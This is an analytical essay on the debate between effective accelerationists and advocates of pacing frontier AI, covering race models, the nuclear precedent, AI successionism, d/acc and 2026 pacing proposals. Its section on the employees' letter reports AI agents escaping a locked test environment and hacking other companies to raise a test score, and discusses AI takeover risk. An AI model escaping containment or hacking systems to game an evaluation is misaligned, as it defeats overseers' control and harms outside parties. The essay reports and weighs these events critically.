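This is probably the best reason to be sceptical of an immediate pause, but it does not support speed without restraint. A company that hurries to AGI and deploys it the same week gets none of the safety benefit that justified the hurry. Bostrom says the leading developer will be a few months ahead, so competition might make the second half of his plan impossible after everyone had carried out the first. His plan also assumes that researchers can contain the system while they test it and that it would behave as well outside the tests. The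 size of the leap after a pause depends on how governments design the pause. One that also covered the largest stocks of chips would leave less of a backlog.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) suggests a way to decide when a laboratory should wait. Another month of research reduces the danger ahead, but it also exposes people to existing systems for another month. Suppose the remaining danger is 10% and a month's research removes a fiftieth of it, or 0.2 percentage points. Waiting is then worthwhile if existing systems add less risk than that over the month. It makes most sense when the danger ahead is large and researchers are learning quickly. A general belief that safety comes from building, or from waiting, isn't enough to decide.

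### Whether restraint concentrates power

Andreessen distrusts regulators for two reasons. Like Beff, he thinks that central officials know too little to plan an economy, an argument he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Like some startup founders, he also fears that established companies will capture the regulators.

A worldwide pause raises Hsu's larger worry about the power of whoever enforced it. Bostrom likewise thinks that the controls needed to enforce a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security, as they well might, AI development would move to the military, where there is less democratic oversight and, in his view, more danger of a coup.

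But power can become concentrated without any regulation. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing and rare skills, so only a few companies can build it. Andreessen says that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, yet he also lists both among his enemies, presumably because he blames governments for the ones that exist. Governments would not be to blame if a company became dominant because its AI was improving faster than anyone else's. A race without restraint could therefore produce the large gap in capability that Verdon himself fears.

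An accelerationist can answer that a company, however large, has no army or prisons and usually has competitors. This is true today and is a good reason to fear states more than companies, but it would be less true of a company whose AI could outwit governments. For now, the strength of the argument depends on the kind of restraint. An agency with power to inspect every computer would be much more dangerous than a rule requiring the largest developers to test their models. Bostrom is fairly comfortable with a leading company choosing to pause and use part of its lead to work on safety. This requires no new powers, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

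### If rivals will build it anyway

Andreessen warns that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Others say the same about AI. After the Future of Life Institute publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had just announced plans for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection and tries to answer it with game theory. Two of the paper's seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute.

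In their model two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hurts both, and pausing is safe. A simplified case shows how the choice works. Suppose the states are equally strong, victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and a state that races against one that has paused is sure to get there first. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If C is the cost of a catastrophe, a state that races alone can expect

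0.85 − 0.15 × C

This equals 0.5 when C is about 2.3. If a catastrophe is less than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good, each state will race whatever the other does, as the think tank assumed. If it is worse than that, each state prefers to pause, provided the other does too. Even a selfish government would presumably consider extinction much worse than this threshold.

The agreement is fragile, though. If one state races, the other faces the 15% risk whether or not it pauses, so pausing would only guarantee that it loses. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust, because the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. They also describe a situation in which the leader would like to pause, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Since governments act on what they believe, the model gives no reason to expect restraint if one of them thinks catastrophe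 is unlikely.

Companies have a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but doubted anyone could enforce it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep improving a technology that might at any moment destroy the whole industry. A firm that stops keeps its existing products and profits. A firm gains by continuing as long as this raises its profits at a faster rate than it adds danger. Past that point, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see what the other is doing, both stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's actions slowly,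 or trust each other too little, they may go on racing until disaster is certain. A moderate improvement in transparency can even do harm, because each firm is then tempted to let the other stop first.

Whether rivals will build the technology anyway therefore depends partly on how many people believe they will. Accelerationists can fairly say that nobody has yet built the monitoring or trust that these models require, but that is a reason to work on both, and it does not make the race desirable. Even well-coordinated firms might go too far, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model they weigh the danger against their own profits rather than everyone's lives.

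Even if someone else would build a technology anyway, a pause can delay it. If the leading developer stops for a year and its nearest rival is six months behind, the frontier doesn't advance for six months, and then the rival takes the lead. The delay may be useful, but the rival may be less careful. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on who the rival is and what the original leader does with the time.

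### The nuclear precedent

Andreessen's main example of harmful caution is the neglect of civilian nuclear power, which he calls "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blames the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until it is shown to be safe. He also recalls President Nixon's 1973 plan for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000.

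There is good evidence that abandoning nuclear power led to more deaths. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that this was costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by fossil fuel pollution in the air. They concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident could think the policy worthwhile. A 2019 version of the study put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

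Worldwide estimates are much larger and less certain. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a calculation that the Chernobyl disaster led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide and the loss of 318 million years of life in democratic countries. The calculation assumes that countries would otherwise have kept building plants at the earlier rate. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a finding that replacing America's reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year, though it does not attribute the industry's decline to the accident.

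So caution can cause deaths, and the people responsible may never notice, because nobody can tell which deaths from air pollution a reactor would have prevented. AI regulators should take that seriously. But German reactors were already operating under strict safety rules, and the case for keeping them open was that engineers had decades of evidence about how they behaved, which nobody has for superintelligence.

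The worst cases also differ. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but the world survived it and could compare its death toll with coal's. Nuclear weapons come from the same science, yet hardly anyone thinks the safety record of reactors is a reason for governments to let weapons spread. Accelerationists would answer that many people in the 1970s and 1980s feared reactors as if they were bombs, and that the fear of AI is the same mistake. They may be right, but the nuclear precedent cannot show whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb.

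### Disagreements about facts and about values

The most important factual disagreements are about the chance of catastrophe and how much a delay would lower it. People also disagree about how many deaths AI would prevent, how soon, and whether rivals would stop if they could monitor each other. Better evidence could in principle settle all of these disagreements.

Evidence could not settle how much future people count, whether imposing a risk is worse than leaving one in place, or whether the decision needs the public's consent. It could partly settle what value to use for Jones's γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists can estimate γ from people's choices, but whether a government should gamble with everyone's lives on the basis of that estimate is a moral question.

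Whether the disagreement about values matters depends on the risk of extinction, how many deaths AI would prevent, and how much safer a delay would make it. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk and AI would prevent every death, a year's delay lowers a 20% risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. That is well above the break-even figure of 0.7 points, so even someone who cares only about people now living should wait. If the risk is 5%, the delay lowers it by half a point. Someone who counts only the living should then go ahead, while someone who counts future people equally should still wait, unless the delay creates other dangers. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even figure falls to 0.07 points, so both should wait at 5%. If delay does not make AI any safer, neither has a reason to wait.

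The case for going as fast as possible therefore depends mostly on one of two factual beliefs, that the danger is very small or that delay does little to reduce it. Someone confident of either can be an accelerationist and care as much about human life as people who want to slow down. But that confidence is hard to justify. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and that in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of comparably bad outcomes. These figures are opinions, not measurements, but 5% is close to the level at which the case for going as fast as possible depends on whether future people count.

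## Would effective accelerationists accept AI replacing people?

E/acc's founding texts allow for the view that human extinction could be acceptable if intelligent machines carried on. Verdon came close to this view in writing, though he later said he expected people and machines to live side by side. Most people who used the e/acc tag probably never held this view, and most arguments about how fast to build AI treat human extinction as a loss.

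### What the founders wrote and said

The first e/acc newsletter, from May 2022, looked forward to the "next evolution of consciousness" and to new forms of life. In the second, Beff called himself a post-humanist and wrote that consciousness could spread to the stars only by moving to "non-biological substrates", such as computer chips. He considered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds, too attached to the human form.

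He compared that attachment to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He also argued that human intelligence would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. This gives people a reason to be glad that earlier species made way for them, but not a reason for any species to welcome its own replacement.

E/acc's website was blunter: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes the line from Business Insider. Neither the line nor the newsletter calls for killing anyone. Moving consciousness to machines could mean copying human minds onto computers, building new minds alongside people, or building them in place of people, and Beff did not specify which.

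On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was afraid that AI would replace humans. Verdon said people would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones. He said there would also be AIs with no connection to biology, and that "both will coexist". He thought capitalism could keep augmented people and these AIs aligned because it already keeps companies aligned, and he regards companies as superintelligences made of people and technology.

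Fridman then raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people had turned wolves into dogs by keeping the useful ones. He expects the market to produce tame AIs in the same way, because customers pay to run the ones that are useful to them.

The comparison with dogs works only while people are choosing. If AI-run companies traded mostly with one another, the market would favour whatever those companies wanted. Verdon also told Fridman that civilisation will converge on whatever arrangement of matter "leads to maximal growth", an arrangement that need not include people.

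Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that merging with machines would help for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow test, and people still play it for enjoyment. Still, the example suggests that people would keep their place in an AI economy by owning things and caring about one another rather than by making the machines more capable.

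Verdon refuses to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. He told Fridman that anxious people imagine frightening futures too easily, and that anyone who could predict such a chaotic system would be rich from trading stocks. Unpredictability is a fair objection to precise numbers, but it applies equally to his own forecast of coexistence.

### Likely, acceptable or desirable

Someone can think that AI successors are likely without approving of them. Hendrycks, for example, believes that selection favours AIs and works to prevent them from succeeding us. Someone can also accept successors under certain conditions without hoping for them, as parents may accept that their grandchildren will live by different values. The claim that replacement is desirable goes much further, because it gives people a reason to bring it about.

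*The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present AI replacing people as some combination of desirable, heroic and inevitable. It predicts that these ideologies will spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and people feel better if they don't see the outcome as a catastrophe. This may explain their appeal, but it does not show that they are wrong. People can also relieve the same discomfort by deciding that the risk is tiny.

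The belief that AI replacing people would be desirable is older than e/acc. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* attributes this account to the physicist Max Tegmark. Page also called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, now campaigns for a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some attendees hoped to merge with AI. One researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

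Vox says that e/acc amplified this way of thinking and that Andreessen, Tan and Altman supported it, but the evidence about the three men is weak. Andreessen's list of "patron saints", Tan's profile tag and investment, and Altman's joke on Twitter show varying degrees of sympathy with e/acc, but not a wish to see people replaced. In his manifesto, Andreessen also looks forward to a population of 50 billion people, which is hard to reconcile with wanting humanity gone.

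Verdon's position is less clear. His newsletter treats non-human successors as desirable. Under its argument, whatever wins the competition for energy has the "will of the universe" behind it, so showing that AI successors are likely is almost enough to show that they are good. But he also told Fridman that he felt a responsibility to the additional humans a larger civilisation could support. He seems to welcome machine successors while expecting people to survive alongside them, and he has not clearly explained what he would want if only the machines could survive.

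### If consciousness is what matters

People can argue for accepting AI successors without relying on e/acc's claims about physics. If a life matters because someone experiences it, then a machine with experiences as rich as a person's would have a life that matters just as much, whatever the machine was made of. A future with many such machines could then be better than a future with fewer people.

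Many people already accept part of this, since they think animals can suffer and that torturing an intelligent alien would be wrong. Alexander can imagine accepting successors who had their own art, science and political squabbles, settled the galaxy and remembered humans fondly, while people stayed on Earth or gradually died out.

The argument is especially stark for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Suppose eight billion people each have one unit of well-being, and the resources they use could instead support 80 billion equally happy digital minds. Replacing the people would raise the total from 8 billion to 80 billion. If there were enough resources for both groups, keeping the people would raise it to 88 billion. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to replace people only when people and machines compete for the same resources, which they eventually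 might because energy and matter are finite.

This is awkward for effective altruists who reason in this way and oppose e/acc. *Astronomical Waste* also considers human minds running on computers, which raises its estimate of lives lost per century of delay from 10²³ to about 10³⁸. Those minds would still be human in some sense, but a simple utilitarian has no reason to require that they be human. Effective altruism does not require utilitarianism, so effective altruists can avoid the conclusion by giving weight to rights or to the interests of people who already exist.

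### Attachment, consciousness and consent

One reply is that people may reasonably care about particular people, not just the total amount of consciousness. Most parents would not exchange their child for a happier one. Vox argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is "always value to someone", and that people are valuable to themselves.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe prefers machines. It is less useful for deciding how to treat conscious machines, because they would be valuable to themselves too. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, though perhaps not the best torch available. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike torches, can care about being replaced.

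Another reply is that the machines might not be conscious, in which case replacement would leave nobody to enjoy the future. Beff saw "no need to worry" about intelligent "zombies", because conscious minds would outcompete them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also inclined to think that intelligence brings consciousness. In *Import AI 427*, Clark (2025) calls self-awareness "a natural dividend of increasing intelligence".

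Consciousness may be useful for intelligence, since evolution produced it in at least one intelligent species, but intelligent systems may not all need it, just as aircraft do not need to flap their wings. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely connected to brain waves, which existing AIs lack, and fears that only a few kinds of useful information processing may involve experience. If so, competition would select for the most capable systems whether or not they were conscious.

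A simple utilitarian might favor replacing people with digital minds even while doubting that those minds are conscious. If digital minds could be a thousand times as numerous as people, and equally happy, a 1% chance that they are conscious would make replacement look ten times better than keeping people. But extinction is irreversible and, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*, delay loses very little value by comparison. Even this utilitarian should therefore want to find out whether digital minds are conscious before letting machines take over.

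Alexander's remaining reply concerns consent. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and just as conscious, yet he expects even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander thinks the aliens' willingness to violate the rights to life, liberty and property shows that they are not as superior as they believe. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace people by force.

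The alien case is a convincing argument against a violent takeover, but people might also die out voluntarily over many generations by having fewer children. This would violate nobody's right to life, although people who wanted humanity to continue would still have reason to regret it. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as machines gradually acquiring most of the world's land and energy through legal trade. Each sale could be voluntary even though few people had agreed to the result. Beff's newsletter recommends "having faith" in the process of adaptation and does not discuss consent.

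### Extinction as a matter of taste

Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News called some of e/acc's ideas "deeply unsettling", particularly Verdon's post-humanism and the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace people as the dominant species. Many of e/acc's opponents share that prediction about AI, but Verdon, unlike them, wants to speed up the process he expects to determine which species dominates.

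In a quip that Language Log quotes, Shear reduces the disagreement between effective altruism and e/acc to "a value judgment" about human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, similarly thought that he and Verdon agreed on what would happen and disagreed only about whether it would be good.

Verdon's answers to Fridman contradict this. He predicted that markets would make AI safe for people, which Yudkowsky does not believe, so the two disagree about facts as well as values. Values also divide the camps less neatly than Shear suggested, since some utilitarians in effective altruism have as little reason as Verdon to insist that the future be human.

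### TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres, like Shear, sees the two camps as closely related. In 2023 Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early, libertarian form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world, and modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. The rationalists here are the online community around LessWrong, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

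Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, promises of utopia and threats of extinction both serve to justify building enormous AI systems and distract from the harm such systems do now. In Truthdig and on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Torres treats e/acc as an extension of these ideologies.

Some evidence supports this lineage. A sympathiser writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is really about everything "we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists", including mind uploading and space expansion. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, also recalls extropianism.

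Critics object that the acronym TESCREAL presents a loose set of acquaintances and influences as a single movement. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, argued that Torres misunderstands the philosophies involved and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines incompatible beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it highly polemical, and Torres replied that this is "in the eye of the beholder".

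TESCREAL is useful for tracing where e/acc's ideas came from, but much less useful for predicting what someone thinks about replacement. Longtermists who want to prevent extinction and successionists who would accept it may both hope to fill the galaxy with minds, but they draw opposite conclusions about what to do now.

Torres has since widened the criticism to the AI industry. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) quotes Altman's assurance that OpenAI wants to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them", and warns that people are getting used to the idea of digitising humanity. The same worry applies to Verdon's preferred future of augmentation, because people who replaced their faculties with machinery one at a time might never face a clear decision about whether to stay human.

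### Reliability engineering and ordinary supporters

The New Atlantis quotes a post in which bayeslord insisted that e/acc supported alignment work. He wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work", though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Verdon also used the term "reliability engineering" when he spoke with Fridman. He said that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and that customers would demand independent audits even if no government required them.

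This is a real commitment to making AI do what its users want, but it is narrower than a commitment to keeping people in charge of the future. A perfectly reliable AI could still put its owner's competitors out of work, and later their children, until machines did nearly everything and most people had no economic power. Reliability engineering would help prevent an accidental catastrophe, but it would not by itself stop the owners of AI from gradually replacing people if they found it profitable.

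Many supporters may never have considered the question. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that anyone who takes AGI seriously should understand e/acc as aiming to replace humanity with machines. But it adds that most of the movement is not that "explicit or even clear-minded" and instead uses AGI as a political symbol for optimism, the technology industry and resistance to regulation.

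People who know the scene tend to think that few effective accelerationists would accept AI replacing people. In LessWrong discussions, one contributor wrote that most supporters simply like new technology and regard slowing AI much as they would regard banning penicillin. Another divided e/acc into several camps and guessed that the smallest is the one that thinks humans deserve to be replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with the e/acc tag endorsed what Mowshowitz understood to be Verdon's position, that human extinction would be acceptable. Mowshowitz is a fierce critic of Verdon, so he had no obvious motive to understate the figure.

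None of this is strong evidence. The forum contributors were describing people they happened to know or read, on a site where many members fear AI. Mowshowitz did not say how the surveys chose respondents or worded the question. The Twitter poll in The New Atlantis asked only about left and right. People asked about AI replacing humans may also be joking, or may imagine a gentle succession over thousands of years while the questioner means a massacre.

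## What positions lie between full speed and a halt?

People who want rapid progress but don't want AI to replace them have alternatives to full speed. They can choose which technologies to speed up, as Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin (2023) proposed in *My techno-optimism*. They can also support pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier AI (the most capable current models) advances without stopping it. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed pacing, though they disagree with their critics, and to some extent with one another, about what it requires.

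### Defensive acceleration

Buterin published his essay a month after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay does great harm. He cites a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger.

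Vitalik Buterin argues that more technology is not enough, because "not just magnitude but also direction matters". Some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do. He thinks profit-seeking companies will not automatically develop the right ones. In his account, opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind them and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, so he thinks standing still is unsafe but people also need to choose a path.

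He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralisation or differential. Its defensive technologies include physical protection, protection against disease, secure software and cryptography, and tools for recognising false information. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), from a one-day event on the subject, adds longevity research and decentralised AI.

Buterin has a political reason for favouring defence. He thinks places that are easy to defend, such as islands, tend to become freer and more open to trade, while places that are easy to attack, such as the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered, tend to produce tyrants. Better defences might therefore make the whole world a little freer and more open to trade.

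The word "differential" recalls differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in his 2002 paper on existential risk. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive is what matters. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, leaving people exposed for five years. If everything advanced twice as fast, the exposure would halve to two and a half years, so general acceleration does help. But speeding up only the defence, so that it arrives in year nine, would remove the exposure completely.

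Protection against pandemics shows how this might work. Suppose that each person with a new airborne virus infects three others. After ten rounds, one case has led to 3^10, or about 59,000, new cases in the latest round. If ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others and the tenth round has only about 58 cases. If cheap home tests then cut the remaining transmission by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. In general, an outbreak shrinks when

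share of transmission prevented > 1 − 1/R

Here R is the number of people each case would infect without the measures. If R = 3, the measures must prevent two thirds of transmission, and these prevent 70%.

Air filters don't require anyone to know in advance which virus is coming or to inspect every laboratory that might release one. Schools and offices can install them one building at a time. This makes d/acc attractive to people who share bayeslord's fear that protection against dangerous inventions will require worldwide surveillance. Filters also illustrate Buterin's point about profit, because a building's owner pays the full cost of its filters, but many of the people they protect never enter the building and would otherwise have caught the virus from someone who did.

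### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

The main objection to d/acc is that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. Vaccine researchers study how viruses evade immunity, and that knowledge would also be useful to someone designing a weapon. Cryptography, one of Buterin's defensive technologies, is another example. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the ability that helps defenders find a weak standard could also help attackers break it.

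Buterin's claim partly answers this objection because it is comparative. He writes that some technologies "much more reliably" make the world better than others, which doesn't require any of them to be harmless. An air filter is almost purely defensive, because nobody can use one to spread disease. A program that finds flaws in software is harder to classify. It favours defenders if they can run it on their own code first and fix the flaws, but it favours attackers if the fixes take years to reach everyone. A supporter of d/acc would therefore have to judge how people will use a technology as well as what it can do.

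General-purpose AI is the hardest case for d/acc, since it could help with nearly every kind of attack and defence. Buterin calls AI fundamentally different from other technologies and argues that it deserves unusual care. D/acc can reduce the damage that people do with AI, for example by making software harder to break into, but better security and vaccines might not stop a system far more capable than its makers.

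### Verdon and Buterin debate

On 25 March 2026 a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm, released a 98-minute debate between Verdon and Buterin. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs, also took part. According to the chapter list in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation, 18 on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs locally, and only eight on whether to slow AI down.

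According to the podcast's summary, Verdon wants progress as quickly as possible, while Buterin wants to accelerate more carefully so that power does not become concentrated and people do not lose control. a16z crypto lists no concessions by either man.

On other questions, Verdon and Buterin agree more than the podcast's title suggests. Both fear concentrated power, and Verdon's support for open-source models would fit within d/acc. They still differ most clearly on whether anyone can steer technology. Verdon told Manifold that nobody can cut off the worst outcomes without also losing disruptive inventions. Buterin thinks people can recognise at least some good directions in advance. Air filters are an example in his favour, but they don't show that anyone could sort AI discoveries equally well.

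Buterin also doubts that a dangerous technology would be safer with a single owner. In 2023 he asked people on three social platforms whether they would rather see such a technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for the delay, whichever monopolist he suggested, even though many of his followers work in or follow technology. His followers are not a representative sample of the public.

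### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

Pacing gained support after an accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

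A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei was among them. By the next day there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

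In an open letter, frontier AI lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues for building these tools early because companies and governments that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse methods.

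In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and had been advancing much faster since the summer. The July incident also worried him, because a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

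He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check safety practices during training as well as test finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

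Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. Amodei suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, and that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

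Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, which had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

### How much time would a waiting period gain?

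A waiting period does not stop research. The company can go on using its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model doubles the speed, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its research by a week, and the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 30 to 45 days. The delay can't exceed the wait, however large s is.

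Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei wants, but only if each new model is so much faster that the old one contributes almost nothing during the wait.

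Even a short wait rules out a mathematical singularity, with endless improvements in a finite time, because the only models at work during any 14-day period are ones that existed when it began. Amodei puts this in practical terms, saying that a limited delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor. But progress may still be much too fast for anyone to supervise.

Other proposals limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies regularly disclose how they use their computers, let independent auditors check, and then shift computing away from research on more capable models. In one illustration, the share for such research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the research share at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence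 explosion by about a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to establish a more durable agreement.

The usual objection about China applies to any slowdown that only the United States adopts. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they learn from American models and would have less advanced work to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. At that ratio, if American companies could use only 15% of their computing power for research on more capable models, they would still have 1.35 times China's entire supply for that research.

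But the American total is split between competitors. Four equal companies would have about a third of a unit each, so China could overtake each of them by pooling its computers. Parrack considers this possibility, and also that export controls on chips could fail. The United States can slow down without losing its lead only while those controls hold and American companies can, if necessary, work together.

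It is unclear what pacing would mean in law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve, with AI advancing quickly when institutions can cope and more slowly when they can't. He also says nobody knows how to put this into practice, so opponents attack things supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

### The charge of regulatory capture

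The investor David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. His argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 10% for a startup with $50 million. VandeHei and Allen also quote his objection that such rules do not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

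Sacks also objected to a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (Mercer, 2026), he put this at about a hundredth of the figure for leading models. Supporters of the law could respond by raising the threshold. But safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, so a higher threshold would exempt some dangerous models.

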